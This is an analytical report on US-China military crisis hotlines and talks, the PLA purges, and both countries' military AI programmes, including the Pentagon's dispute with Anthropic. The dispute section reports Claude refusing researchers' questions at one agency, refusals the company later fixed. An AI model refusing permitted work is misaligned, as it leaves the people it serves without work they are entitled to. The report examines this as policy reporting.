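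The two positions differ on where the danger comes from. A hotline helps, whatever the politics, if the danger comes mainly from misunderstanding. But if it comes mainly from the United States operating forces off China's coast and arming Taiwan, a hotline makes that activity safer without reducing it. Both views can be partly true. Even if a Chinese and an American pilot disagree completely about whether the American should be there, they share an interest in avoiding a collision like the one in 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot.

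### Why China refuses to talk

The simplest explanation is that Beijing withholds talks to punish Washington. The timing fits very well, since China broke off contacts after arms sales in 2008 and 2010, after Pelosi's visit in 2022, and after arms sales again in 2024. Refusing to talk hurts China less than sanctions or a show of force would. It also denies Washington something American officials keep saying they want, so it becomes more useful to Beijing the more urgently they ask.

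China does not always suspend military talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Within days of the policy talks of December 2025, the Trump administration announced sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, among the largest ever. China imposed sanctions on American arms companies and held the "Justice Mission 2025" exercise around the island, yet the maritime safety talks went ahead the following May. Xi was preparing to receive Trump in Beijing that month, which probably made a suspension less attractive. Chinese leaders seem to decide each time whether suspending talks is worth the damage it might do elsewhere in the relationship.

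Another explanation is that Beijing does not want encounters to become too safe, because that would make it easier for the United States to operate near China. Suppose each surveillance flight has a one in 20,000 chance of ending in a collision, and better rules and faster communication halve that risk. If the United States then doubled its flights, the expected number of collisions would stay the same, but China would face twice as much surveillance. A Chinese planner who expects this has reason to leave some danger in place. An American planner would answer that the number of missions depends on intelligence needs and available aircraft, and hardly at all on the fear of a collision.

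Li Shangfu's remarks in Singapore fit this explanation, and so do Chinese complaints at the safety talks about American patrols. But if it were the main reason for the refusals, China should have been least willing to restore the talks about safe encounters. Instead, the two countries have held those talks regularly since 2024, through the 2025 trade war and a change of American president. The explanation accounts better for how little the talks produce than for whether they take place, because Chinese officers can attend and repeat that the patrols should stop without agreeing to any rule that would make the patrols easier.

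Some of the silence may come from the PLA's subordination to the Communist Party rather than from bargaining. Its officers may lack authority to tell foreigners anything until the Party's leaders have settled on an account of what happened. This would explain why the Americans had to wait twelve hours for a proper conversation in 2001. It may also explain the silence over the balloon. Biden later said at a fundraiser, without offering evidence, that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If he was right, no Chinese officer could have explained it by telephone until someone had told Xi and Xi had decided what to say.

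The two governments have also disagreed about who should speak to whom. In 2021 Austin tried to reach Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, because Xu helped command the PLA and the defence minister did not. China insisted that the minister was Austin's proper counterpart. The minister's position has since weakened. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) notes that Dong, unlike earlier defence ministers, is not a member of the commission and does not hold the customary government rank of state councillor.

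Lack of authority can explain a delay of hours or a day, but not a suspension of seventeen months or a refusal that came with a published reason. In a crisis, though, the first hours could matter most, and an American president would have no way of telling whether Chinese officers were silent because they were angry, waiting for instructions or about to attack. Silence meant as a penalty is less alarming than silence from officers who do not yet know what they may say, because Xi could end the penalty with an order. If his officers were still waiting for instructions, he might not have enough time to calm things down, even if he wanted to.

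### The missing generals

Since 2023 Xi has removed so many senior officers that fewer may be left to take a call. Saunders and King measured the effect with a dataset from the Pentagon's National Defense University that covers the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries from 2002 to 2025. Saunders directs a centre on the Chinese military at the university, and King is a former research intern there. They count a meeting as senior-level if the Chinese officer holds at least the grade of deputy theatre commander.

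| PLA contacts with all foreign militaries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-level meetings | 86 | 53 |
| Of these, trips abroad | 43 | 18 |
| Meetings on the margins of larger conferences | 50 | 30 |
| Meetings held by Dong Jun | 57 | 43 |
| Meetings held by Zhang Youxia, commission vice chairman | 9 | 1 |

Senior-level meetings fell by 38 percent in a year and trips abroad by 58 percent. Saunders and King write that the purges were "almost certainly" the cause. Officers under investigation usually cannot travel or meet foreigners, and by early 2026 Xi had purged five of the six military members of the Central Military Commission. At the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that the PLA hosts in Beijing, four senior officers held 25 side meetings in 2024. In 2025 only Dong was available, and he held 13. Zhang's only meeting that year was in Moscow, and Saunders and King suggest that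 his superiors let him go partly because Russia was very unlikely to allow him to defect.

The role of the shortage of generals is inferred from timing, and other things changed too. Dong did not attend the annual Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore in 2025, after holding ten meetings there the year before. Saunders and King suggest he may have been avoiding Pete Hegseth, the new American defence secretary, or that Beijing wanted to promote its own forum. Still, combined exercises with foreign militaries fell only from 29 to 25, as one would expect if China was short of generals but still interested in foreign contacts.

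The purges explain the American case poorly. The 2022 suspension came before they began, and contacts with the United States grew in 2025 and 2026, when the purges were at their height. Saunders and King list the United States among the countries whose meetings the PLA protected as its total number of meetings fell. Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos in November 2024, the same month the Financial Times reported that Dong was under investigation for corruption. But he met other ministers at the same conference, so his refusal to meet Austin was a choice and not the result of an investigation keeping him from foreigners.

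The figures also exclude most regular contacts with the United States. The officers who attend the policy talks and the crisis working group rank too low for the dataset, so the totals would stay the same even if those meetings stopped.

The purges have changed who would answer an American call. General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, held the first call with his American counterpart after the 2023 summit, and Zhang Youxia met Biden's national security adviser in Beijing in August 2024. Xi removed both in January 2026. Three months earlier, the Party had expelled the commander of the Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan. When Saunders and King published in July 2026, the only vice chairman left on the Central Military Commission was Zhang Shengmin, who heads its anticorruption body. They expected the shortage of senior officers to last until Xi appointed permanent replacements, probably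 by the Party congress in autumn 2027. An officer promoted into one of these posts has seen his predecessor removed, and may be slow to tell an American anything his superiors have not cleared.

### The revival since 2025

Hegseth and Dong spoke by secure video in September 2025 and met in Malaysia at the end of October, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. According to UA.News, they agreed to establish military communication channels, although the two militaries already had several. In November, officers held the maritime safety talks in Honolulu (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025).

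The policy talks followed in Washington on 15 and 16 December. According to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), Smith told Major General Ye Jiang, his Chinese counterpart, that the United States wanted a wider range of contacts with the PLA to support strategic stability and calm crises. He added that American interests in the region were "scoped and reasonable" and that the Pentagon was ready to defend them.

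The two militaries added more meetings in 2026. After the May session in Hawaii, officers met again for maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. They agreed on topics for 2027, a modest sign that both sides expect the talks to continue. UDN reported that the American side listed the commands that took part, while the Chinese side did not disclose its participants.

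The most important meeting for Taiwan was between Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command and General Yang Zhibin, the new commander of China's Eastern Theater, who would run any blockade of the island. They met at a conference of regional defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, which China's defence ministry reported on 4 September. It was the first meeting at that level for two years, and neither side has published what they said. Having met may help the two commanders judge each other in a crisis, but they would still need permission to call each other.

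The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's defence ministry said it was the group's fourth meeting, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Some press accounts called it the first, apparently because it was the first since the two governments announced plans for a new crisis agreement in September. The Pentagon describes the group as annual, but it has met only four times in six years.

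The officials at the annual US-China crisis communications talks were also fairly junior. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the leaders as Cynthia Carras, a principal director in the Pentagon's policy office, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a regional bureau in the PLA's cooperation office (not the pilot of the same name who died in 2001). Officials at this level can draft procedures and test equipment, but neither leader would decide what to do after a collision. China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days after it ended, according to *SCMP*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

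On 26 November a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the hundred or more navy and coast guard vessels recently active in the western Pacific. A US think tank had called the activity an unannounced exercise. The ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that the PLA's training was entirely legitimate, according to the transcript on the PLA's news website (中国军网, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). The Chinese government treats Taiwan as an internal matter and would say that it owes foreigners no notice. But a large unannounced exercise is one of the most likely causes of the "misunderstanding and miscalculation" that the working group is meant to prevent.

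Explanations for the revival differ. Smith credits Hegseth with "repairing a once broken" channel through respectful conversation. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst whom Robson interviewed, thinks Trump's willingness to absorb the costs of a trade war earned Beijing's respect and made it easier to offer cooperation. Chinese officials credit the two presidents. The dates fit the Chinese account best, since the defence ministers met the day after one summit and the promise of a crisis agreement came out of another.

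This is a weakness if the channels are meant to last regardless of politics. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who doubt how much Trump is still in charge after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In the week of the summit, his administration tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and the analysts expected Beijing to respond in kind to further restrictions. Suspending military talks has been one of Beijing's usual responses.

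### The unfinished memorandum

The main product of the revival is still a draft memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. The two militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible" at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but by early December neither government had announced a signature.

Kommersant reports that China proposed the memorandum and wants it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. *防台海擦槍走火？美中研擬軍事危機協議 傳1原因進展緩慢*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, adds that one source described a broader dispute within the US government about how far to cooperate with China. These accounts all repeat a single South China Morning Post article based on three unnamed sources, so the split is plausible but not established, and none specifies each department's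 position.

American officials might disagree for several reasons. A narrow text about ships and aircraft would add little to the rules of 2014 and 2015. A broader one, covering Taiwan or nuclear weapons, might include China's wording about respecting core interests, and it would give Beijing something more valuable to suspend next time. Since 2000, Congress has also barred the Pentagon from exchanges that would expose the PLA to advanced American military skills, and some officials apply the ban cautiously.

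China's eagerness is harder to explain if it wants encounters to stay dangerous. Chinese leaders may have become more worried about accidents as their own forces operate further from home. At the three-way summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgements, according to Global Times. The newspaper also quoted a Chinese military commentator, Song Zhongping, who said that hotlines and similar arrangements would help to protect peace in the region. American officials have said similar things for years. Alternatively, Beijing may mainly want a signed document showing that the United States treats it as an equal. The text would help to show which explanation is right, because a government worried about accidents would want it to include response times and named contacts, which recognition alone would not require.

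The US and Chinese governments have so far published no details of how the channels would work, who could activate them or what each side would have to do, according to *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*, from the Mexican news outlet Info7.

### Would anyone answer?

More meetings do not by themselves make a Chinese officer more likely to take a call after a collision. The Watch, a magazine published by US Northern Command, cites Politico's judgement that the talks held up to April 2025 "didn't provide a reliable crisis communications link" between the most senior leaders or between commanders at sea and in the air. Talks have been more frequent since then, but nobody has reported an agreement to create one. A Chinese analyst quoted by the Taiwanese site thinks the existing arrangements are fit only for tactical incidents, such as a close pass between aircraft,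 and could not cope with a crisis involving nuclear weapons, Taiwan, the South China Sea or Korea. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said there was still no institutionalised system for managing a crisis at the top level.

Other rivals have done more to keep their military channels working. Operators in Washington and Moscow have tested their leaders' hotline every hour since the 1960s, including when relations were bad. In Syria, American and Russian officers shared a telephone line from 2015 to keep their aircraft apart. In February 2018, several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a position in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russians, who answered and said that the attackers were not theirs. US aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. The call did not prevent the battle, but it let the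 Americans check that they were not about to fight the Russian army, and the two militaries did not clash.

A US-China line that could do as much would need a duty officer at each end at all hours, with permission to state basic facts, such as that a ship is sinking or that no attack is under way, before the leaders had agreed on a full account. The two sides would have to test the line regularly, including when nothing was wrong, so that a call was not itself alarming. Both governments would also have to promise to keep it open if they suspended other military contacts in the future. They could do all this without agreeing about Taiwan or American patrols, but Xi would have to let a fairly junior officer speak to a foreigner without asking first, which is a lot to expect from a leader who has just purged most of his high command.

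Visits are the next thing to watch, though they are weaker evidence that the channels work. According to The Korea Times, Washington had been preparing for months for Hegseth and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, to travel to China separately. Paparo may also go, which would make him the first head of his command to visit since 2015. When a reporter asked on 26 November whether Hegseth was welcome, Chen answered that the two militaries were in regular dialogue and that relations were generally stable. A better test will be whether a Chinese officer answers when an American officer calls on the day of the next big arms sale to Taiwan or the next collision.

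## What military AI is each side building and using?

While US and Chinese officers were restoring contact, both militaries were buying software to shorten the time between seeing a target and firing at it. The Pentagon publishes many of its plans, and American commanders have talked openly about using AI in combat. The PLA discloses much less, so analysts study its journals, parades and requests to suppliers. These sources show what the PLA wants more reliably than what it has.

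### The American strategy

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, set out his department's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader.

Three of the projects concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two others concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth's one-line description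 doesn't make clear what will be built. The last two are for office work. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to three million soldiers and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents automates routine tasks.

The memorandum is full of deadlines.

| What Hegseth ordered | By when |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency names at least three more projects to follow the seven | 8 February 2026 |
| The services hand over catalogues of their data | 8 February 2026 |
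| Officials put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services | 8 July 2026 |
| The seven projects give their first demonstrations, by the people who will use them | 9 July 2026 |
| Suppliers' newest models reach the forces | Within 30 days of public release |

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and judged that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means that a system does what its makers and users intend. He grouped testing and certification with policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. An exercise planned without meaningful use of AI may have its funding reviewed. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy their systems, but Hegseth asked for no equivalent report on errors, at least in the unclassified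 text.

This approach is defensible because armed forces adopt new tools slowly, and soldiers using a program in the field find faults that testers miss. But the 30-day rule leaves testers less than a month to learn how each new model behaves. Without checking, nobody would know if a model that summarises reports better than its predecessor is worse at judging whether a ship is hostile.

### Money and suppliers

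For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. About $9.4 billion of this was for drone aircraft. The total is a poor measure of US spending on military AI because it includes airframes and engines as well as software, and leaves out classified work and AI that programmes buy under other headings. Hegseth's memorandum lists two further sources of funding, the 2025 tax and spending law and a reserve that the department withholds from its other budgets, but gives no amounts.

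In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make the large language models behind popular chatbots. The data-analysis company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the best-known American program for sorting intelligence and preparing strikes. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

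### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the uses. But Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the company enforced these limits through its contract and safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", in line with Hegseth's January memorandum.

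Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations American forces may carry out, and that a model that refused an instruction during an operation could lead to deaths. To some extent they were arguing about different things. If Claude was too unreliable to control a weapon, the Pentagon had its own reasons not to use it for that, and the limit on surveillance did not depend on the model's reliability. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on the military use of its models.

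The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree or lose its $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic refused, and Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with it. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic challenged both decisions, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differed partly because the laws did. The California case depended on the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit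 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm.

The Pentagon's evidence was fairly weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told officials a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Amodei had written in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations, which is hard to reconcile with that warning. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, and that the company had already fixed the refusals.

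Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep the company out of its contracts. Other suppliers have seen that a refusal can lose them Pentagon work, so limits on American military AI now depend more on the Pentagon's own rules than on its suppliers' terms.

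### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It now requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

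The directive is a departmental policy, not a law, so a secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, though he must report the change to Congress. Hegseth did not mention the directive in his January memorandum, but he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his orders, and his new board could in principle waive the reviews. It is therefore uncertain how much the 2023 directive constrains a given programme.

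Also, the directive concerns weapons, while most of the AI in use sorts information. A program that recommends 50 targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves all of them.

### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization means connecting them to networks that collect and share data. Intelligentization means using AI to interpret that data and partly control the weapons. Xi Jinping listed the stages in this order in 2020, but the PLA is pursuing the last two together.

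The last stage, intelligentization, began as a loose idea. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) observed that the PLA had not adopted a definition of it, let alone a formal plan, and that some PLA theorists were comparing the future to Star Wars. By 2024 PLA writers had become more practical. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. They found that PLA writers mostly wanted AI to speed up kill chains by recognising targets, combining information from different sensors, coordinating groups of drones and keeping data flowing between them. The writers also often discussed logistics.

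Official plans are less specific. In its October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's leadership called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent" forces and of ways to counter them, but gave no numbers or budgets. On 30 July 2026, Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), describes a session on modernising the armed forces as a whole. Xi spent one sentence on military AI, calling for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also talked about loyalty to the Party, corruption and the goals for 2027. Some newspapers presented the session as a meeting about military AI. One example is *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’*,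 a report by the Indian news agency PTI.

"Gradually" suggests a much slower pace than "speed wins", although a summary for the press is a poor guide to how fast the PLA is moving. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested software that allows one operator to control more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. The report did not establish how they would cope if an enemy jammed their radio links, and Wang and colleagues take the large number of Chinese papers on communications as a sign that the PLA has not solved this problem.

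PLA writers also complain that the military has too little data to train its AI systems and that many commanders do not understand AI. They worry that an enemy could exploit hidden flaws in the software, or that officers will see only information that confirms what they already believe. They wrote much less about escalation or about systems escaping human control, according to Wang and colleagues, who suggest both as subjects for talks with the United States. Chinese officers are at least aware of these two dangers, since PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, published articles raising them in 2023.

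### What the PLA asks companies for

Procurement notices are more practical than journal articles because someone intends to spend money on what they describe. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on requests about command, intelligence and targeting.

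The requests vary widely. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast unrest from news and social media, calculate satellite orbits, translate Ukrainian documents, or identify the sound of a submarine. One buyer wanted a library of source material in at least ten languages for making fake videos, and another wanted a program to detect such videos. Many requests were aimed at American strengths, especially warships, submarines and satellites.

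PLA leaders have long doubted the ability of their own officers, few of whom have seen combat, and according to Probasco and colleagues, they hope decision-support software can make up for these officers' weaknesses. Xi's purges have probably increased the need for such software by removing experienced commanders. The purges may also make the software harder to use well, since an officer has to know his job well to recognize a bad recommendation.

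None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and delivery times of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. An earlier CSET study counted PLA awards, rather than requests, over the same two years. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* reports that the study found 2,857 awards to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than once. The other 78 percent won a single award, which is consistent with the PLA running many small experiments and not yet having settled on products to buy in quantity.

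This evidence has serious gaps. The PLA does not publish classified requests, which presumably include its most important projects. The notices were partly meant to attract companies new to military work, so they may over-represent the kind of software those companies can write. The notices are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

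Recorded Future, an American security company, judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and Chinese arms makers have "very likely" adapted both Chinese and foreign large language models. The company sells intelligence about such threats, so its judgments call for some caution, but it would be surprising if the PLA had not tried to use them.

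### From sensor to decision

There is more evidence from both countries on finding and choosing targets than on any other use of military AI. American forces divide this work into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, select a weapon and a time, attack, and assess the damage.

The staff begin with far more data than people can look at, from satellites, patrol aircraft, underwater microphones and radio receivers. In Maven, image-recognition software marks objects that look like ships, vehicles or launchers. The PLA has asked for the same kind of software for optical and radar images and for sonar. AI saves the most labour at this stage, but it also produces many false alarms. Suppose the images show 2,000 ships, of which 20 are warships and the rest are merchant ships. A program that recognises 95 percent of the warships and wrongly marks 2 percent of the merchant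 ships will flag 19 warships and about 40 merchant ships. About two-thirds of its flags will be wrong, even though it classifies about 98 percent of the ships correctly.

To fix the target, the staff compare each flag with other evidence, such as radar signals or the ship's own position reports. Data-fusion software does this automatically. If a second sensor confirms 90 percent of the flagged warships and only 5 percent of the flagged merchant ships, about 17 warships and two merchant ships remain. The improvement depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. A decoy that looks and transmits like a destroyer could fool both, and adding more sensors of the same kinds would make the staff more confident without helping them detect it.

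An hour after it was last sighted, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. Tracking software predicts where the ship is likely to be and can direct the next satellite or drone there. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking, according to Probasco and colleagues. That makes sense because the Chinese navy's main problem in a war over Taiwan would be locating American ships far from China's coast.

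Selecting a weapon requires more judgement. The staff have to know which weapons are in range, how many the target's defences would stop, and what else they might need the weapons for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how companies on the American side have built programs that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose complete kill chains to soldiers. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its commands divides the work into "sense, make sense, and act" and uses AI mainly in the "make sense" stage. Agent Network is meant to go further by letting AI agents help carry out the kill chain.

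In an article, two officers of an air defence brigade in China's Eastern Theater have proposed an even more automated process. Their term, which Wang and colleagues translate as "order-dispatch", is the one that Chinese delivery and ride-hailing companies use. Commanders would publish a constantly updated list of targets instead of giving each target to a particular unit in advance. Software would compare the available weapons, assign each strike to one of them, much as a ride-hailing app assigns the nearest driver, and "autonomously" complete the kill chain. There is no public evidence that the PLA has such a system.

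Someone still has to decide whether to attack. Wang and colleagues argue that AI is well suited to finding and identifying targets but less suited to tactical decisions, because the models of late 2025 lacked a reliable understanding of how the world works. They allow that some decisions are simple enough to automate. Commercial models have improved since then, so AI may now be suited to more of these decisions. A commander may have less control in practice than the formal procedure gives him. If software proposes 60 targets in an hour, he has one minute for each, which is enough to check for an obvious mistake but not to go back to the original images.

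After an attack, software can compare before-and-after images to estimate the damage. The PLA has asked for this too, though less often. An error at this stage matters almost as much as one at the start, because a commander who wrongly thinks he missed may fire again, and one who wrongly thinks he succeeded may send his ships into danger.

### Use in war

American forces have used AI in several recent campaigns. An official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. People checked its suggestions, which was necessary because the software made many mistakes. Bloomberg reported that month that soldiers in one American corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while the Maven software managed about 60 percent, and less than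 30 percent in snow. Those figures are old and the software has presumably improved, but the drop in snow shows that its accuracy can fall sharply when conditions differ from those in its training data.

American forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, attributes this to Al Jazeera. This doesn't establish what Claude did, which could range from planning part of the raid to summarising documents beforehand.

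The largest use of military AI so far appears to have been in the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using several AI tools to sift through data, which cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the US government also kept using its version of Claude after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, but this does not show that the model helped to choose targets in Iran. Cooper's statement is good evidence that the tools were in use but weaker evidence that they worked well, because the Pentagon has not published how often they were wrong.

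PLA officers followed the Iran war closely. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* describes a PLA Daily commentary that said the US military was the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations. The commentary's author wanted the PLA to adopt AI faster and so had a motive to make the American achievement sound impressive.

There is no comparable evidence of the PLA using AI in combat. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Pakistani pilots used Chinese fighters and missiles against India in May 2025, which tested the equipment but not the PLA's own staffs or software. Chinese officers are trying to learn from other militaries. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, cites a report in The Economist that PLA soldiers had trained in drone warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. That report relies on anonymous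 sources familiar with European intelligence.

### Who is ahead?

The United States is ahead in documented use and probably in experience. Its staffs have used these tools under pressure, and Hegseth says in his memorandum that no other military can match its two decades of operational data. CSET studied 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of the experts writing them worried about the American lead in developing and fielding AI. Those articles came before the surge in Chinese commercial AI.

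Some of the apparent American lead may come from Chinese secrecy, though that secrecy could hide failures as easily as successes. Outsiders can read a memorandum from Hegseth, follow lawsuits about Claude and listen to an admiral describe his tools, but the PLA allows nothing similar. China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for military AI, and much of the relevant research takes place in universities and companies that also do civilian work. So nobody outside China can say whether it spends more or less on military AI than the United States.

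The PLA's 9,000 requests also can't be compared directly with Hegseth's seven projects, because a request might produce a prototype that nobody uses, while GenAI.mil alone is meant for three million people. The PLA displayed autonomous combat aircraft and drones for land and sea at its parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder, but this proves only that someone built them. It would be more useful to know how many units have a system, how often they train with it and how it performs when it loses its data link. The PLA publishes none of this information, and the Pentagon publishes little of it.

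Experience against Iran might also be less useful in the Pacific. American aircraft collecting images over Iran faced weaker air defences than China's. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam radio links, attack satellites and set out decoys from the start. A program that had found launchers in the desert might do badly at sea if it lost many of its sensors and the opponent had spent years working out how to fool it. Neither side has used its software in combat under those conditions.

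## Does the rivalry set the pace and character of military AI?

Officials and military writers in both countries cite the other side's progress as a reason to hurry with military AI. They may well be sincere, but armed forces also buy AI because companies keep improving it and cheap drones have done well in other countries' wars. The rivalry could affect the pace at which the two militaries acquire these systems. It could also affect the systems' character, meaning how much they do without a person and how thoroughly they are tested. Without a rival, a government might buy AI just as fast but test it more carefully.

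### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI does not meet the usual criteria for an arms race. He took the criteria from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who set them out in 1979. An arms race requires two states of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. The growth must come from their competition with each other, not from domestic causes. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25 percent, as in the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

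Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and linked policies, but he argued that they do not meet the one about spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers also tend not to call the whole competition over AI an arms race, though they allow that it could include one in military uses.

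Scharre's figure supports a narrower conclusion than he drew from it. Wallace measured how fast military spending grows, while the 0.7 percent is only AI's share of the budget. An item that small could not have driven up the whole budget, but it could still have grown very fast. If $5 billion doubled every year, it would reach $40 billion after three years.

The Pentagon has since expanded its plans, requesting $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026 and $53.6 billion for 2027. The new request pools all its work on unmanned systems under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that received only $225.9 million for 2026, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* gives an increase of more than 24,000 percent because it looks at that office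 alone.

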